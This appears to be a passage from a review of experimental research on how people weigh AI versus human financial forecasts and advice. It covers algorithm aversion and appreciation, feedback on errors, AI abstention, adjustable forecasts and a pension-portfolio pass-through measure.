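One group read that the AI used ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data. Another read that it used a method with the properties of a "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator", and a third that it used a deep neural network. The fourth group read nothing about the method, and its slope was 0.38. The slope was 0.57 for the group that read about ordinary least squares. The other two descriptions made no significant difference.

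The researchers conclude that complexity makes people less likely to follow a forecast. However, people followed the neural network about as much as an AI with no stated method, so the evidence better supports the conclusion that ordinary least squares made people more likely to follow a forecast. The reason isn't obvious, but some participants may have remembered the method from a statistics course or liked the word "ordinary".

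Participants were not responding to the quality of the method. Under standard assumptions, ordinary least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator, so two of the groups may have read descriptions of the same technique. Stradi and Verdickt also cite earlier research which found that deep learning predicts share returns better than ordinary least squares does. Telling people which method was used could therefore lead them to follow the worse forecast more closely.

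The group that read nothing about the method saw almost the same text as the AI-only group in the first experiment, but its slope was 0.38 instead of 0.50. That difference is about twice the effect of adding AI to the analysts' label. It may have come from chance or from the word "advanced", which appeared only in the first experiment. Either way, comparing an AI label from one study with a human label from another would be risky.

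### Adding information to the label

After giving their second forecast, participants in the first experiment received further information. For instance, some learned that companies' earnings should rise by 5%, and others imagined that the forecast had fallen from 5% to 3% after six months. They then rated on a five-point scale whether their own estimate would improve or worsen.

The news moved people in the expected direction, and Stradi and Verdickt found no significant evidence that its effect depended on the source. They conclude that the source does not amplify people's reactions to what a forecast contains, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference between sources. Adding the earnings estimate raised answers by about 0.26 points on average. The estimated extra effect when it came from analysts with AI was 0.33 points, which is larger than that average effect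 but not statistically significant.

### Preferring a person but following the AI

The adviser people choose is not always the one whose advice they follow most closely.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three incentivised experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But in an experiment where they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

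Researchers can also measure both which adviser a person prefers and how that person uses advice. In two studies, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 and 578 people which adviser they preferred and had them play an investment game for real money. Each person received either AI or human advice, over 32 rounds in one study and 26 in the other. This lets researchers check whether people who say they would rather not have AI advice then ignore it. Musso points out in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that it had been unclear whether a preference for humans affects how people use advice.

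Part of any gap between preference and behaviour may come from how researchers measure them. A choice between two advisers shows which one people prefer but not by how much, which researchers can measure from the weight people give to advice. Suppose everyone would give a person's forecast a weight of 0.50 and an AI's forecast a weight of 0.48. If they have to choose one adviser, they will all choose the person, and the experimenter will report a unanimous preference for humans. If half of them instead receive the person's forecast and half receive the AI's, the average weights will differ by only 0.02, and the experimenter will probably report no difference.

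This can't fully explain Merkle's finding that people followed the AI more than the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. An experimenter could test this by having people choose an adviser, read recommendations from both and then choose again. If Merkle is right, many who first chose the professional should switch to the AI. If they chose the professional for another reason, such as wanting someone to hold responsible for a loss, reading the recommendations should make less difference.

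Stradi and Verdickt also report a gap between trust and behaviour, but theirs is less convincing. They note that women rated their trust in AI at only 3.8 out of 7 and still moved towards its forecasts. However, the question was whether AI's analyses are more trustworthy than those of Goldman Sachs. Someone who answers just below the middle of the scale trusts the AI nearly as much as a leading investment bank, so following its forecast doesn't contradict their answer.

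The preference for a human adviser still matters outside the laboratory, because people there usually choose a source before they see any advice. If only 40% of people consult an AI, and those who do move halfway towards its forecast, the average movement across the whole population is 20% of the distance. An experiment that gives everyone the AI's forecast would record 50%. Experiments that assign the adviser can show how people would respond to AI advice, but researchers need to measure separately how many would ask for it.

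### The label and the advice itself

Label experiments leave out, by design, most of the ways an AI differs from a person. A chatbot can write a longer explanation than a busy adviser would, adapt it to the user and answer follow-up questions immediately. To measure the effects of these differences, experimenters have to let people use advice that an AI has produced.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better by every relevant standard. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less.

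The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as coming from a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the outcome. People seem to have ignored this good reason to be suspicious. A label may have little effect once people are talking with a persuasive adviser.

If the AI's advice is better written or more persuasive than the person's, people could follow it more closely even if they dislike the label. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs advice from both sources under both labels. The acceptance rates in this example are invented:

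| | Labelled as a person's advice | Labelled as an AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 50% | 45% |
| Written by an AI | 65% | 60% |

Here the AI label lowers acceptance by 5 percentage points, and the AI's writing raises it by 15. An experimenter who changes only the label will report algorithm aversion. Another who compares a real adviser with a real chatbot, each correctly labelled, will see 50% acceptance for the adviser and 60% for the chatbot, and will report algorithm appreciation. Both reports would be correct for the same group of people. If ChatGPT's recommendations were more appealing than the professional's, this could explain why Merkle's results differ from Stradi and Verdickt's.

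Two of the four groups in the table receive false labels, which an economics journal might not accept. Experimenters can reduce the problem by having a person review the AI's text and take responsibility for it, so that it is fair to call the text that person's advice. Some banks may eventually work this way. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which customers of a European savings bank received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say.

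An AI can also seem more human while still being labeled an AI. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research in which people imagined getting investment advice from an AI or from their romantic partner. According to its full title, simple human-like features could make the AI as trusted as the partner. Experiments that give the AI a name, a face or a friendly tone are therefore likely to get different results from those that present only a number.

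### Which person the AI competes with

In one version of the study, the AI had no such features. Participants considered two real Fidelity funds, a US bond fund as the safe option and an emerging markets fund as the risky one. They were more likely to listen to their partner, or to a partner who had used AI, than to an AI alone. Their decisions depended more on feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being than on confidence in the adviser's ability to analyse data.

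A partner probably knows less about emerging markets than an AI does, so a human adviser can have advantages besides expertise, such as caring about the person they advise. A label experiment with an anonymous analyst doesn't test this advantage, because participants have no reason to think that the analyst cares about them. The result might be different for someone who has had the same financial adviser for twenty years. But people in the study only imagined the conversation with their partner, and some may have felt that ignoring their partner would be disloyal.

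In surveys too, trust in AI depends on what it is compared with. *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More Than Finfluencers And Media* (Faridi, 2026) reports on a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or planned to buy some within a year. In that survey, 56% trusted AI tools, more than trusted traditional media or online personalities. In the Gallup poll of American adults, by contrast, far more people had confidence in human financial advisors than in AI. The two surveys covered different countries and age groups, but their results are compatible, since someone can trust an AI more than an influencer and less than a professional advisor.

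Experimenters should choose the human source that people would actually use instead of the AI, and describe it fully. That may be a qualified adviser for someone with a large pension, but it may well be a friend or a stranger on social media for a young person buying a first share. An experiment that compared AI with Goldman Sachs analysts would understate AI's influence on that young person.

### Time and money

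The older studies may also be out of date. In 2009, many people would have had no experience of getting advice from a machine. Stradi and Verdickt describe their 2024 work as repeating the test by Önkal and colleagues when people are more aware of AI, and they still found that people saw AI as somewhat less credible. Merkle's 2025 findings are more favourable to AI, and the chatbot that Greubel and colleagues used in 2026 did better than human advisers.

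The evidence does not establish that algorithm aversion is disappearing. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation more than three years before ChatGPT existed, and the recent experiments let people see recommendations or talk to a chatbot, while Stradi and Verdickt showed a short text with a number in it. To measure change over time, researchers would have to repeat one of these experiments with the same text, the same labels and similar participants. Even then, the label "ChatGPT" would refer to a much more capable system than it did in September 2024, so a change in reliance could be a sensible response to better technology.

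Differences in pay could also matter. Stradi and Verdickt promised €50 to each of the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual return a year later, an average of about 14 cents for each of the 1,800 participants in the first experiment. This rule also gave participants a reason to avoid popular answers, since someone who submitted 5% along with hundreds of others was unlikely to be among the five winners. A participant who believed the AI completely might still have entered 7%. In the Osaka experiment, each student's pay depended only on their own error, so students had no such reason to avoid the forecast.

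Larger payments would not necessarily favour either source. People with more to lose might study the forecast and care less about who made it, or they might want a human expert because a mistake would be costly. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning both the label and the size of the payment, then checking whether the label's effect grows or shrinks as the payment rises.

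## Letting people see the AI succeed and fail

In most of the experiments described so far, participants decided whether to follow an AI without learning how its earlier forecasts had turned out. People who use a real forecasting tool eventually find out, and they will see even a good tool make many mistakes. Experimenters can imitate this by showing participants a forecast and then the true outcome, and later having them decide whether to rely on the same forecaster again.

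### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the source of the claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. It reports five studies, none about finance, with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted the percentile rank that real business students had achieved among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same information, such as test scores and work experience.

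The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions about students and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the results, a third made their own predictions and saw the model's as well as the results, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result. The choice covered all ten students, so participants couldn't use the model's predictions for some and their own for others.

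People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, and most of them relied on their own forecasts instead. The reported test statistics imply that seeing both their own results and the model's lowered the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points, compared with people who had not seen the model perform. The model was more accurate on the predictions that counted, missing by 22 percentiles while people missed by about 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

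The fall was smaller, at roughly 12 to 16 points, in two studies in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another study, participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier, and the fall was a little over 20 points, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better, so most were not simply reacting to seeing it lose.

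Seeing a person's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the person. In the first study, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 among those who had seen neither forecaster's results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.7 among those who had seen neither and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not significant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

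Part of the difference may come from what people expected beforehand. Participants who had seen no results thought that 47% of the model's predictions and 37% of their own would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The true figures were about 18% and 14%, so they had overestimated the model by more than themselves. But disappointment does not fully explain the choice. People who had seen both forecasters still estimated, on average, that the model would be this accurate 37% of the time and that they would be 32% of the time, yet most of them bet on themselves.

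The payment rule also affected how often people chose the model. In the second study, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, but those paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles chose the model less often than those paid according to their average error. The easier target made people more confident in their own predictions without changing their confidence in the model. Paying for near misses may therefore increase the algorithm aversion that an experiment finds.

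More recent evidence suggests that people gradually rely less on an AI as they see it make more errors, rather than abandoning it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw a generative AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

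If people had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and had cared only about average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their actual bids fell by 6 cents rather than 20. They had to write the instructions themselves, which may explain why they bid so little after seeing only one error. The experiment didn't compare the tool with a human forecaster or designer, so it doesn't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

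### Forty rounds of share forecasts

Watching an algorithm perform does not always make people less willing to use it. In the Osaka share-price experiment, students who saw the algorithm's errors during practice relied on it about as much as, or more than, students who saw only their own errors. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) found that reliance rose substantially over many rounds of feedback.

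In November 2020, 143 students at a German university forecast whether an invented share would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Four factors determined its price, together with a random shock:

price = 32A + B − 18C + 44D + shock

The students knew this formula and how likely each shock was, and before every round they learned the new values of the four factors. They could make their own forecast or leave it to a "forecasting computer", which applied the formula and ignored the shock. Without the shock, the factors would move the price by less than €10 in one direction. There was a 30% chance of a shock of €10 or more in the opposite direction, so the computer was right 70% of the time, which the students also knew.

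Each correct forecast earned 50 cents. Over the 40 rounds, a student who guessed would earn about €10, and one who always used the computer would earn about €14. A student could also earn about €14 by applying the formula with a pocket calculator, but this took 160 multiplications and left room for mistakes. Always using the computer was therefore the best strategy. An experimenter could not be confident of that if the forecasts were of real share prices.

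After every round, the students saw how the price had moved, how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the computer. This is how often they used it:

| Rounds | Share of forecasts left to the computer |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 25% |
| 6–10 | 42% |
| 11–15 | 46% |
| 16–20 | 49% |
| 21–40 | 51% |

Students doubled their use of the computer, but almost all of the increase came in the first half. In the last 20 rounds, they still made about half of the forecasts themselves, even though the screen kept showing them what this cost. Over the whole experiment, they used the computer 46% of the time. If they guessed in all the other rounds, their expected earnings were about €11.80, or €2.20 less than they could have had. The true loss was probably slightly smaller, because five students consistently worked out the forecasts by hand.

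Several differences could explain why experience increased reliance here but reduced it in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues. The German students knew in advance that the computer would be wrong 30% of the time, so its mistakes should not have disappointed them. They could also try it for one round and change their minds, whereas the admissions officers made a single choice for all ten predictions. Finally, the students began with a low opinion of the computer, which feedback could raise, and only 28% used it in the first round. The American participants had begun with more confidence in the model than in themselves, so feedback could lower their opinion of it.

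However, Filiz and colleagues gave everyone the same feedback, so they can't show that feedback caused the increase. Some students may have got bored with forecasting and let the computer do it. An experimenter could test this by randomly withholding the results from half the participants and comparing the two groups in the last rounds. Using the computer was also free, and people who have paid for advice might react differently when they see it fail.

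### Gambling on a nearly perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation for why people turn down a forecaster they know is better on average. They argue that people have what they call diminishing sensitivity to error, which means that each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between being off by 0 and being off by 2 feels much bigger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

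Suppose an AI's forecast is always off by 4, and a human's forecast is either exactly right or off by 9, with equal chances. The AI's average error is 4 and the human's is 4.5, so the AI is slightly better. Now suppose a person feels each error as its square root. The AI's error always feels like 2. The human's feels like either 0 or 3, which averages 1.5, so this person will choose the human.

The choice depends on how quickly sensitivity falls:

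| How bad an error feels | AI, always off by 4 | Human, off by 0 or 9 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its square | 16 | 40.5 | AI |
| Its actual size | 4 | 4.5 | AI |
| Its square root | 2 | 1.5 | Human |
| 1 for any error, 0 for none | 1 | 0.5 | Human |

More generally, if an error of size e feels like e raised to the power α, the human forecaster seems better whenever α is below about 0.85. Even mild diminishing sensitivity is enough in this example because the two forecasters' average errors are so close.

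The same idea could explain why people are more reluctant to use algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose an AI's error is 1 and a person's is 3. Under the square-root rule, these feel like 1 and 1.73, a difference of 0.73. In a noisier setting, the errors might be 16 and 18. The AI's error is still smaller by 2, but the felt difference is only 0.24, which a small preference for one's own judgement could outweigh. Since share prices are very noisy, people may reject even the best possible forecasting tool for investments, as Dietvorst and Bharti suggest.

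The evidence comes from nine studies with 4,820 participants. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes some of them. In one, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more unpredictable the task, the more often they chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. Their choice depended more on whether they believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

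That belief does not explain the earlier results. In the larger of the two airline studies from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how likely each forecaster was to be perfect, and participants in every group on average rated the model more likely to be perfect than themselves. Among those who gave the model the better chance, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. People who care mainly about perfect forecasts should have chosen the model, so something else must have put some of them off.

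*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports more signs of diminishing sensitivity in sixteen newer studies. In one, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. Someone who wanted to avoid large errors would have answered 3 or 4, but 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5. In two similar studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to choose the most common value, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Participants may have thought that "predict" means "name the most likely outcome". But in other studies with money at stake, which compared models built to avoid large errors with models built to be exactly right more often, people also preferred the second kind.

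*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021) reports a representative survey on how many errors people would accept from algorithms, including ones used in credit scoring. It found no indication of diminishing sensitivity. This is a weak objection to Dietvorst and Bharti's theory, because the survey was about the number of wrong decisions, while the theory is mainly about how far a forecast is from the truth. The theory also can't explain why the German students avoided the computer, because a rise-or-fall forecast can only be right or wrong.

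Experimenters who want to test the theory with share prices need to choose the payment rule carefully. Under the Osaka rule, which takes away 10 points for each percentage point of error, a participant in the example would earn 160 points every time by choosing the AI and 155 on average by choosing the human. Choosing the human would therefore mean accepting lower average pay for a chance of a perfect forecast. If the experimenter instead paid only for forecasts within 3% of the true price, choosing the AI would never earn anything, and choosing the human would earn the full amount half of the time. Participants would then have a financial reason to choose the human, however they felt about errors.

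### Runs of successes

An AI's successes and failures also come in a particular order. An AI that was right in six of its last eight forecasts may have started badly and then had a run of successes, or the reverse. People sometimes expect a run to continue (the hot-hand belief) and sometimes expect it to end (the gambler's fallacy).

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested how people interpret an AI's record of successes and failures. They recruited 900 people online and, as planned in advance, dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, which left 810. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to "count on" the next outcome being a success. One group read that the records showed how well an AI model had predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. A second group read that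 a person had made the predictions, and a third that the records came from dice rolls, which counted as successes if they beat a fixed but unknown number.

All three groups saw the same records under different labels, and every label was true. The researchers had collected many predictions from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, many from people, and many simulated dice rolls, then picked records that occurred in all three sets.

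Participants relied heavily on the number of past successes. A little over 20% counted on the AI's next prediction when it had mostly failed, and about 80% did when it had mostly succeeded. The average difference in this share between the two kinds of record was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for people and 30 for dice.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", somewhere between a person and a machine. The evidence is strong for a gap between AI and dice but weaker for one between AI and people. A comparison of participants' average reactions showed no significant difference between AI and people. A regression on the separate decisions did show one, but it assumed that everyone with the same label reacts equally strongly to successes. If people differ in this, the regression overstates how certain the gap is.

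A much smaller change in people's beliefs could produce the 56-point difference. Someone who thinks the AI has a 51% chance of success after a good record and a 49% chance after a bad one should rely on it only after the good one. Still, a good record of this length is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who guesses will get at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time.

People reacted least to the dice record, even though it should have been the most informative. If every number from one to six was equally likely to be the number to beat, the chance of another success is about 70% after six successes in eight rolls and about 30% after two.

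The order of the successes mattered much less for the AI than for dice. The researchers compared records that ended in a run of successes, such as four in a row, with the same records reversed. For dice, a late run made people about 13 percentage points less likely to count on another success, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. For AI and human forecasters, the difference was close to zero on average. A late run didn't make people more confident in the AI, and if anything, it may have made them slightly less confident in the regression.

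Participants then learned how many of their 24 decisions had been correct, and chose whether an AI's or a person's record would come next. The researchers could influence this score without lying. Many of the records had occurred several times, sometimes before a success and sometimes before a failure, so they could choose which real outcome to use. In the AI and human groups, people assigned to good feedback got about 16 decisions right, and people assigned to bad feedback got about 8 right.

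| Records seen so far | Chose the AI after good feedback | Chose the AI after bad feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 65% | 47% |
| Human | 75% | 88% |
| Dice | 79% | 84% |

Bad feedback made people less likely to stay with the source they knew, by 18 points when the source was an AI and 13 when it was human. The difference was not significant, so this result does not show that people punish an AI more harshly than a person.

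Another comparison in the same data looks more like algorithm aversion. About 82% of the dice group, who had seen neither forecaster, chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had seen human records but only about 57% of those who had seen AI records. Seeing the AI fail seems to have reduced the share who chose it, but seeing people fail did not reduce the share who chose a person. This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found, although some participants may just have wanted to see something new. Choosing the AI also did not quite mean relying on it. Participants earned money for judging correctly whether the next prediction would succeed, so a predictably wrong forecaster would have been as useful to them as a predictably right one.

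### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

An AI could avoid some visible failures by staying silent when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this makes people more willing to follow the advice it does give. The 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or valuing a stock. They answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned which answers were right.

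One group received advice from the AI on every decision. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
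|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The effect differed significantly between the two kinds of participant. People who considered themselves skilled accepted more of the later advice if the AI had sometimes declined to give any. The others accepted slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. Average acceptance across all participants was about 64% whether or not the AI had sometimes declined, so the average alone would suggest that declining had no effect.

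Among the self-rated experts, withholding advice some of the time seems to have kept acceptance from falling rather than made them more receptive. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The advice was always sound and nobody received feedback, so people can become less willing to accept an AI's advice without seeing it make a mistake.

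Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own opinion. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. They also measured effort after the decisions, when people who had ignored the advice may have remembered it as more of a nuisance.

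The comparison group may have had another reason to lose patience with the AI. Every decision had two good options. On the two decisions where the other group's AI stayed silent, this group's AI recommended the good option that the participant had not chosen, so participants who had already chosen well saw it disagree for no obvious benefit. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but only 115 participants counted as experts, and only some of them were in the comparison group. Adding a third group whose AI confirmed good answers on those two decisions would show whether silence increased later acceptance or needless disagreement reduced it.

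The AI also withheld advice at random, although participants had read that it would give advice when this was likely to help. Randomness let the researchers separate the effect of withholding advice from the effect of better advice, but an economics journal might object to the inaccurate description. The description would be true of a real system that withheld advice only when it was unsure. The advice that system did give would also be better on average, which might make people more willing to follow it if they could see the results.

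## Letting people adjust the forecast, and giving them reasons

People may reject an AI's forecast because they can't correct it or don't know how the AI arrived at it. Designers can respond by letting people adjust the forecast or by giving reasons for it. In several experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The evidence that giving reasons increases use is weaker, and greater use has not always led to better decisions.

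### An algorithm that people can change

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on adjustment. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of real American high school students to predict the students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. A statistical model predicted the same ranks, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 predictions, most of them decided once whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

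In the first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth group didn't have to choose whether to use the model, because they saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

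A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Preferring an adjustable model is reasonable, because anyone who likes its forecasts can leave them alone. But the model is typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so a change of 2 hardly matters, and the value of the corrections can't explain a rise from 47% to 68%. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecast but don't much care how much.

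The wording of the options may also have contributed. In the first study, people who couldn't adjust the model's estimates could choose to "use only" those estimates. The adjustable options left out "only" and mentioned changing the estimates "if need be", which makes them sound like a sensible compromise. An experimenter could check this by describing the fixed model without the word "only".

Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further study, being allowed to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The two increases did not differ significantly. People seem to dislike committing to anyone else's forecasts, whether a person or a machine made them.

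### What adjusting costs

In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method that the researchers assigned. They then saw their average error and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form, even though they had seen that it made mistakes. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
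| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment did not detectably increase the error, while free adjustment increased it by about 2 percentiles. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly chose whether to offer each person limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

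A limit protects accuracy because a forecast within 2 percentiles of the model's can be at most 2 percentiles further from the truth. To see whether the right to adjust is worth that risk, a designer can calculate:

average benefit = share of people who use the model × average reduction in their error

In the third study, the unchanged model's forecasts were off by 6.3 percentiles less than people's own. If 47% of people use the model, as in the second study, the average benefit is about 3.0 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.3 on average, so they would have gained about 5.0 percentiles even if every change had made the forecast worse. If 68% use the model, the average benefit is then 3.4 percentiles. Allowing small adjustments is therefore still better here than allowing none, provided that the people it persuades to use the model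 are no better at forecasting than the rest.

Unlimited adjustment is riskier. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the same kind of task to 292 people in Switzerland, who chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit the forecast unchanged and about 73% of the time when they could adjust it freely, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

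This may have happened because people had the same information as the algorithm. If a student's profile suggests a high score and the student does badly, the profile misleads both the participant and the algorithm. Someone who sees only the same share-price graph as an AI can't correct its forecast for unexpected news. But someone who has heard about a takeover might make a large and useful correction. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that a tight limit on adjustments may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

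Letting people revise a forecast also doesn't ensure that they distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. In a study by Tse and colleagues, students without practice relied on both about equally when they could enter any number.

### Showing how the model works

If people want to adjust forecasts because they don't understand them, showing them how the model works might be enough. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. The model started from a base number and added or subtracted bicycles for each of six factors, such as temperature and time of day. About half of the participants saw graphs of what each factor contributed. Everyone knew the model was off by 80 bicycles on average.

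Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles if they chose the model. Allowing adjustments raised the share choosing the model from 51% to 74%, much as in the earlier experiments. The graphs made little difference: 64% chose the model after seeing them and 60% without them.

The 95% confidence interval for that 4-point difference, calculated from the number of people in each group, runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18, so a worthwhile effect is still possible. People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles instead of 116, but this could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy. They found no sign that the graphs changed how useful the right to adjust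 was.

A third group saw every forecast and could change it by any amount. Their average error was 100 bicycles, compared with 110 for the people who could adjust by up to 50 and 128 for those who could not adjust at all. Free adjustment did at least as well as limited adjustment here, partly because everyone in the free group saw the model's forecasts, while the quarter of the limited group who turned the model down had to forecast without it. A test of whether a limit helps should therefore compare people who all see the forecast.

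### Two recommendations for one pension

The bicycle graphs described the model in general. An AI can also give reasons for a particular recommendation, as it did for some participants in the South Korean pension experiment by Choi and colleagues. Each participant saw one of these two AI portfolios before revising their own:

| Products | Aggressive portfolio | Conservative portfolio |
|---|---|---|
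| Low risk | 20% | 40% |
| Moderate or moderately high risk | 20% | 40% |
| High or very high risk | 60% | 20% |

GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o the conservative one, from the same product table and instructions. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. A saver who asked the same model twice could easily have received two different portfolios.

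The study's main result, about 37%, is a measure that the researchers call pass-through:

pass-through = difference between the two groups' average final portfolios ÷ difference between the two recommendations

Suppose there are only two funds, one safe and one risky. The aggressive advice is to put 70% in the risky fund and the conservative advice is to put 20% in it. This table shows two ways in which people might respond:

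| | Advice followed halfway | Same change whatever the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Risky share at the start | 40% | 10% |
| Final share after aggressive advice | 55% | 20% |
| Final share after conservative advice | 30% | 20% |
| Average weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Pass-through | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first case, the final portfolios differ by 25 points and the recommendations by 50, so pass-through is 0.5. Everyone moves halfway from their starting point to the advice, so the weight of advice is also 0.5.

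In the second case, everyone decides that 10% was too cautious and moves to 20%, whatever the AI recommends. This looks like full acceptance of the conservative advice (a weight of 1) and slight acceptance of the aggressive advice (a weight of 0.17). The average weight is 0.58, although the advice had no effect. Pass-through is zero because both groups end up at 20%. Pass-through therefore measures the effect of the advice's content, while the weight of advice can include changes that people would have made anyway.

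With eleven products, the researchers first have to turn each portfolio into a single number:

position = sum of [(aggressive − conservative) × (person's − conservative)] ÷ sum of [(aggressive − conservative)²]

Each word stands for the percentage of one product in that portfolio, and the sums run over all eleven products. The conservative recommendation has a position of 0 and the aggressive one a position of 1. If someone starts with the conservative portfolio, they might move 10% of their savings from Product 1, whose principal is guaranteed, to Product 11, which is very risky. The aggressive portfolio has 10 points less of Product 1 and 25 points more of Product 11, so the upper sum is 10 × 10 + 25 × 10 = 350. The lower sum is 1,350, so the person's position becomes 0.26. Moving the same money from Product 1 to Product 2 would leave the position at 0, because the aggressive portfolio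 also has 10 points less of Product 2.

Pass-through is the difference between the groups' average final positions. After adjusting for where people started, Choi and colleagues estimate it at 0.368, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.303 to 0.433.

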